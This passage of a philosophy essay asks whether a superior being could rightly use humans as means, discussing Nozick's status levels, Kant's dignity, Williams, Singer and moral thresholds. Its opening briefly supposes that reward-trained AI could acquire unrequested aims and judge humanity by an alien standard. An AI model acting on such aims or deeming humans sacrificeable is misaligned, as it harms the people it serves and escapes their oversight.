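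Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to large language models. He argues that no computer could evaluate all the interacting possibilities in a real situation, so an intelligent system needs values to direct its attention to what is relevant. This is a good reason to think that a capable AI must have some grasp of what people care about. But that grasp doesn't make a system kind, since a swindler needs it too. Human writing also contains Nordau's book and Holmes's opinion, along with many objections to them, and a model could learn from the works or from the objections.

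Heylighen also argues that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from what users ask. If so, a model that called humanity degenerate would be applying a person's standard, and we could argue with that person. His argument is less convincing for systems that developers also train by rewarding success at tasks. Such training can produce aims that nobody asked for, and an AI with those aims might judge us by a standard no human has ever held.

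## Whether a superior being could rightly use humans as means

A being far above us might exceed us in whatever way we exceed animals, without considering us degenerate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy could have the same relation to us that people usually think we have to animals and, if so, whether they could justifiably use us for their own ends. Most people who kill pigs for food or infect mice to test drugs would defend this by pointing to something that humans have and those animals lack. A visitor with far more of that quality than we have could apparently offer the same defence for using us.

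### Nozick's three levels

Nozick's *Constraints and Animals* examines a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". This position allows us to sacrifice an animal if others gain more than it loses, but forbids sacrificing a human for other people, let alone for animals. A vet could hurt one rabbit to spare ten others the same pain, but could not hurt a child to spare any number of rabbits.

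Nozick thought this view gave animals too little weight. It seems to forbid causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. It also lets people sacrifice animals almost without limit, as a utility monster would sacrifice us, if people always gain more from eating an animal than the animal loses.

The position has two levels, and Nozick saw room for three:

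- **Status 1:** Nobody may sacrifice the being for the sake of any other.
- **Status 2:** Others may sacrifice it, but only for beings higher on the scale.
- **Status 3:** Others may sacrifice it for beings at its own level or higher.

If animals have status 3 and humans have status 1, nothing we know of has status 2. Nozick wrote, "Perhaps we occupy status 2!" Humans have never met anything above them, so in practice status 1 and status 2 have always given them the same protection. Most people are sure that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, but this doesn't help us choose between status 1 and status 2, because all six patients are human.

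Nozick then imagined visitors who pass through all our stages of moral development as children and go on through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they say those stages enabled them to see that it is right to sacrifice us for their well-being. Nozick was unsure how much their opinion should count. We are fallible, and they may understand something we don't, but a later stage isn't always a better one. He pointed out that nobody recommends senility on the grounds that it comes after the other stages.

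Nozick argued that a person who exists has claims even against a creator who made that person in order to violate those claims. His example is a couple who have an extra child only because they plan to eat it when it is three, and who argue that three years of life are better than none. By the same reasoning, visitors who had bred humans for their organs could not excuse themselves by saying that these humans would otherwise never have lived.

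### Using someone merely as a means

Immanuel Kant would have put humans in status 1. His Formula of Humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". This still allows some use of other people. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that diners use waiters to get food, and waiters use diners to get tips.

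On one account in the encyclopedia, you use someone if you deliberately do something to or with them for some purpose and intend their presence or participation to help you achieve it. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child doesn't use the spectator, who is only in the way.

It is harder to say when someone uses another person *merely* as a means. Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. He wrote that the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment, and philosophers have read "cannot" in several ways:

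- It may be logically impossible for the lender to share the borrower's aim, because nobody can make a loan while aiming never to get the money back. But a mugger's victim might happen to want the mugger to have the money, and the mugger would still be using him merely as a means.
- The lie may prevent the lender from choosing whether to help. But lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain also give him no choice, and they hardly seem to wrong him.
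- It may be irrational for the lender to share the borrower's aim, because doing so would defeat other aims that he won't give up, such as paying his rent.

On the second and third readings, a superior being acts wrongly if it takes an organ by force from someone who needs it to live. A being that asked for the organ, told the truth and accepted a refusal would not be using anyone merely as a means. A being that deceived people into agreeing would be using them merely as a means, as the borrower does.

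### Why dignity has no degrees

In a 1786 essay on how human history might have begun, Kant described early humans coming to see themselves as ends, and other animals as means to human ends. According to VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal*, this step makes humans the equals of all rational beings, including God. Kant added that higher beings might surpass us beyond comparison in natural gifts and still have no right to use us as they please.

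His reason rests on the difference between price and dignity. A thing has a price if an equivalent can replace it, whereas a thing with dignity has no equivalent. If a human were worth 1 and a superior being 100, a hundred humans would be a fair exchange for one superior being, and both would have a price.

Interpreters disagree about where dignity comes from. Some trace it to a feature of human beings, and others think we have it only because the moral law demands respect for humanity. Kumar argues that it depends on both. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that humanity is a status and not a kind of value. Having this status means belonging to the group of beings for whom our principles must be able to hold as universal laws. This helps explain why dignity has no degrees, since a cleverer member of a group is no more a member than the others. *Kantian Ethics as an Ethics of Dignity*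 adds that people keep their dignity while their powers of reason grow, fluctuate and decline.

None of this explains why reason should be the condition for membership. Nozick asked why being very smart should limit how others may treat you. He noted that the ability to make agreements shows that a being can respect limits on how it treats others, but not what limits they should respect in treating it. He guessed that the answer involved the meaning of life, because a being that can shape its life by an overall plan can give it meaning. But he saw that someone could then propose to maximise total meaning, and superior beings might have more meaningful lives than ours.

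Kant's view also leaves animals outside the group. He opposed cruelty to them mainly because he thought it makes people crueller to one another. Nozick doubted this, and asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. If animals are mere means, a superior being that drew the line just above us would be making the same kind of judgement. Kant could say this line was in the wrong place, but he would need to defend drawing his between humans and animals.

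### A boat and a liver

Suppose a flood has stranded a human on one roof and a superior being on another, and the only boat can reach one of them before both roofs collapse. In a second case, the superior being will die unless surgeons take the whole liver of a healthy human who refuses to donate it.

If the crew sends the boat to the superior being, the crew isn't using the human, because it would do the same if the other roof were empty. The surgeons would be using the human, because their plan wouldn't work without one. So someone can think that the superior being should get the boat and also that it may not have the liver. Its stronger claim to the boat doesn't entitle it to use us.

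There are also two reasons to send the boat to the superior being. It might be a super-beneficiary, or it might be what Shulman and Bostrom call a super-patient, a being with a higher moral status than ours. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who would weight each interest by the status of the being that has it. Suppose rescue is worth 10 units to the human, whose status is 1. A super-beneficiary with the same status might gain 50. A super-patient might gain only 10 but have a status of 5, so its interest would also count as 50. Either would get the boat, but only the super-patient's pain would matter more than an equally bad pain of ours.

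If moral decisions depended only on adding up weighted interests, the super-patient would get the liver too, since 50 is more than 10. To protect the human, we need a constraint as well as weights. The philosopher Nicholas Agar allows for both. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* reports his view that raising a being's status entitles it to more benefits and makes it less liable to certain harms. The boat is a benefit, and losing a liver is a harm. A superior being could have a stronger claim to rescue and more protection from harm without reducing our protection. It may take the liver only if our protection holds against equals and inferiors but not superiors, as it would in status 2.

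Humans could lose a great deal even if nobody ever used them as means. For example, if rescuers sent every boat to save superior beings, every stranded human would drown.

It may not be clear how many beings are waiting for the boat. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. If it splits while the boat is on its way, the crew has to decide whether it is weighing one being against one or one against a hundred. Schwitzgebel suspects there may be no definite answer, and that we might count the monster as one being for some purposes and give it more weight for others.

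### Thresholds and supra-persons

If drugs or genetic engineering greatly improved people's minds, some of their descendants might become superior beings, called supra-persons or post-persons, with a higher moral status than persons have. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, describes the worry that enhancement could create such beings and that their existence could harm ordinary humans, perhaps by making it permissible to harm us in ways that are now wrong.

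The philosopher Allen Buchanan questions both parts. He thinks that every being that qualifies as a person has the same moral status. According to David DeGrazia's *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), the qualifying characteristic Buchanan has in mind is accountability for reasons, which adults have because they can explain and answer for what they do. On this view, a being that reasoned far better than us would still have the same moral status as us, because no status is higher than a person's.

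In John Rawls's well-known comparison, people might differ in their abilities and still be equally persons, just as all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the edge.

Jeff McMahan has looked for a reason to draw such a circle and has not found one that satisfies him. Suppose we could score mental capacities, and a dog scored 15, a typical adult 70 and a superior being 700, with the threshold for entering the circle at 50. The 55 points between the dog and the adult would make an enormous moral difference, but the 630 points between the adult and the superior being would make none. If we have a higher status than dogs because our capacities are valuable, it is hard to see why much greater capacities would not give a being a higher status still. This troubles McMahan because the belief that all humans are equal also seems to depend on a threshold.

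Buchanan's best reply is probably that accountability has a different kind of value from strength or memory, because we either can or can't owe a being an explanation that it can understand and dispute. But children become accountable gradually, so the group of accountable beings has no sharp boundary. Nozick's visitors might also be accountable for reasons we can't follow at all, which looks very much like a second group within the first.

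DeGrazia argues that people who accept a threshold in moral status between animals and persons should accept that there could be another above us. He would rather give up levels of moral status. All sentient beings would then have moral status, and we would treat them differently only where their interests and capacities called for it. On this view, a superior being would not outrank us. But anyone who adopts the view has to explain, without appealing to rank, why a surgeon may take a pig's heart valve for a patient but not a human's.

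Schwitzgebel suggests that higher status might depend on something we can't imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't consider moral rules, and it doesn't know that it lacks this ability. Perhaps we lack some further quality in the same way. If several different qualities contribute to moral status, we have no clear reason to assume that humans have them all. But this shows only that such a quality is possible. If a visitor claimed that having it entitled them to our livers, we couldn't check whether they had it.

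Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, are possible. He thinks it would be bad to create them because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for them, as researchers now sacrifice animals for people. If we never create post-persons, they lose nothing, because they never exist. Douglas agrees that Buchanan's reply fails, but thinks the objection to enhancement has a different answer.

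Agar's argument is strongest if post-persons could rightly take our livers. If they had only a stronger claim to the boat, ordinary people would still have a reason not to create them, but a weaker one, much like the reason not to create super-beneficiaries. Even if post-persons were permitted to take our livers, it wouldn't follow that we had to let them, just as a boxer has a right to try to hit his opponent, but the opponent has an equal right to duck.

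### Bernard Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to look for the quality that makes humans worth protecting. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he denied that the universe contains any scale of importance on which humans could rank high or low. Humans are more important to us, he argued, and that is all we need to mean when we put them first. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are.

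Peter Singer calls this attitude a prejudice, like racism. Williams replied that when racists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought it enough to say that someone was black, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being," by contrast, seems to work as a reason without such support. He admitted that the attitude could still be a very deep prejudice.

Williams also answered Nozick. People who eat meat may think it is acceptable to eat animals because animals' understanding is below a certain level, not because it is so far below ours. If so, their greater intelligence would give much smarter visitors no right to eat us. This threshold view needs a reason for putting the threshold where it is. In any case, Williams thought it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights if they proposed to eat us, and that we would defend ourselves as we would against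 a tiger.

Williams's harder case involves aliens who are benevolent, fair and farsighted. They know our history well and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they have removed us. Some humans want to collaborate because they accept the aliens' moral principles. Others resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams, who ended by asking "Which side are you on?", thought that loyalty to one's species was a real ethical idea, which we rarely have to put into words because no other animal can argue back.

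Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and political purges to make any doubt look like treason. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find our removal the only way to prevent much greater misery and injustice. But if our removal really were the only way, he said, we should side with what is right rather than with our own tribe. Julian Savulescu also rejected Williams's defence. He argued that belonging to a species matters no more in itself than belonging to a race or sex, and that other kinds of beings could have whatever capacities give humans their moral status.

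Singer is right that loyalty can't make a cause just. But even if the universe would be better without us, it doesn't follow that the aliens may remove us. An impartial judge who accepted Kant's constraint would side with the resisters even with no loyalty to humans. Williams himself noted that moral principles shared by all rational beings would not necessarily favour the collaborators.

He also argued that the impartial point of view is a bad guide, because if we felt all the suffering in the world as vividly as our own, we would find it unendurable and would destroy the planet if we could. This argument is less persuasive because it considers an observer who cares only about suffering. An observer who also felt everyone's joys might want the planet to carry on.

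The aliens could also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on Nonhuman Animals*, discusses a 1983 review in which Nozick suggested that members of any species may give extra weight to their own, as lions could if they were moral agents. In the flood, a human crew could then row to the human and an alien crew to the alien. But while loyalty affects whom we may help, it doesn't permit us to use others. A mother may save her own daughter first, but she may not cut out a neighbour's liver for her. Loyalty also doesn't give the aliens a reason to spare us, so if they wanted our livers, Williams would have had a reason to resist but not an argument that they were wrong.

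Loyalty may not even follow species boundaries. Shulman and Bostrom consider the idea that we may favour those who share our social lives. They point out that these could include our digital advisers and assistants, who might be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world.

### People with cognitive disabilities

If a superior being ranks above us because of its abilities, then more able humans also rank above less able ones. We don't normally accept this. As Schwitzgebel observes, nobody thinks that people deserve more moral consideration for being more rational, productive or creative than others, or for feeling stronger joys and sorrows.

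Most humans might count as equals if we rounded their scores to the nearest hundred, but some people have cognitive disabilities so severe that their scores would be closer to a dog's than to a typical adult's. Nearly every mental ability that most humans have and animals lack is also missing in some humans. The eugenicists were wrong about many of the people they sterilised, but this argument doesn't depend on their mistakes.

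The table uses the same invented scores as before and gives a person with a profound disability a hypothetical score of 15, the same as the dog's.

| What gives a being its status | Dog (15) | Person with a profound disability (15) | Typical adult (70) | Superior being (700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score | Low | Low | Higher | Highest |
| Reaching a threshold of 50 | Less than full | Less than full | Full | Full |
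| Reaching a threshold of 10 | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| The typical score of its species | Low | Higher | Higher | Highest |

In the first row, the superior being ranks above the typical adult, who ranks above the person with a disability. Someone who accepts the first ranking can't easily reject the second. With a threshold of 50, the typical adult and the superior being are equals, but the person with a disability still doesn't count as their equal.

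The view in the last row, which judges individuals by their species, protects that person. *Do only rational humans possess dignity?* defends a view of this kind on Kant's behalf, proposing that all humans have dignity because they belong to the only moral species. But if superior beings arrived, humans would no longer be the only moral species. Nozick also noticed that judging individuals by their species could mean treating two otherwise identical beings differently. Suppose a superior being is profoundly disabled by the standards of its own kind and has a mind exactly like a typical human's. Under the view in the last row, it would outrank every human, including those with the same abilities. That seems absurd, but it is hard to reject this result while using the same rule to rank a human above a dog with the same score.

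We might instead protect people with disabilities because of their ties to us, as someone's daughter or neighbour. Those ties give us strong reasons to care for them. But aliens without such ties would have no reason of this kind to leave these people alone.

A threshold of 10 protects everyone in the table, and it is easier to justify than a threshold of 50 if it marks the point where a being can feel, because feeling makes it possible for a life to go well or badly for the one living it. But this threshold also gives the dog, and probably the pig and the mouse, the same protection as us. It would then be wrong to infect mice to test drugs, however many people the drugs might save. Nozick thought that the pleasure Americans get from eating meat did not justify killing animals, but he stopped well short of giving animals the same moral weight as people. Anyone who does give them the same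 weight has a simple answer to the visitors, who could no longer defend using us by pointing to what we rightly do to animals.
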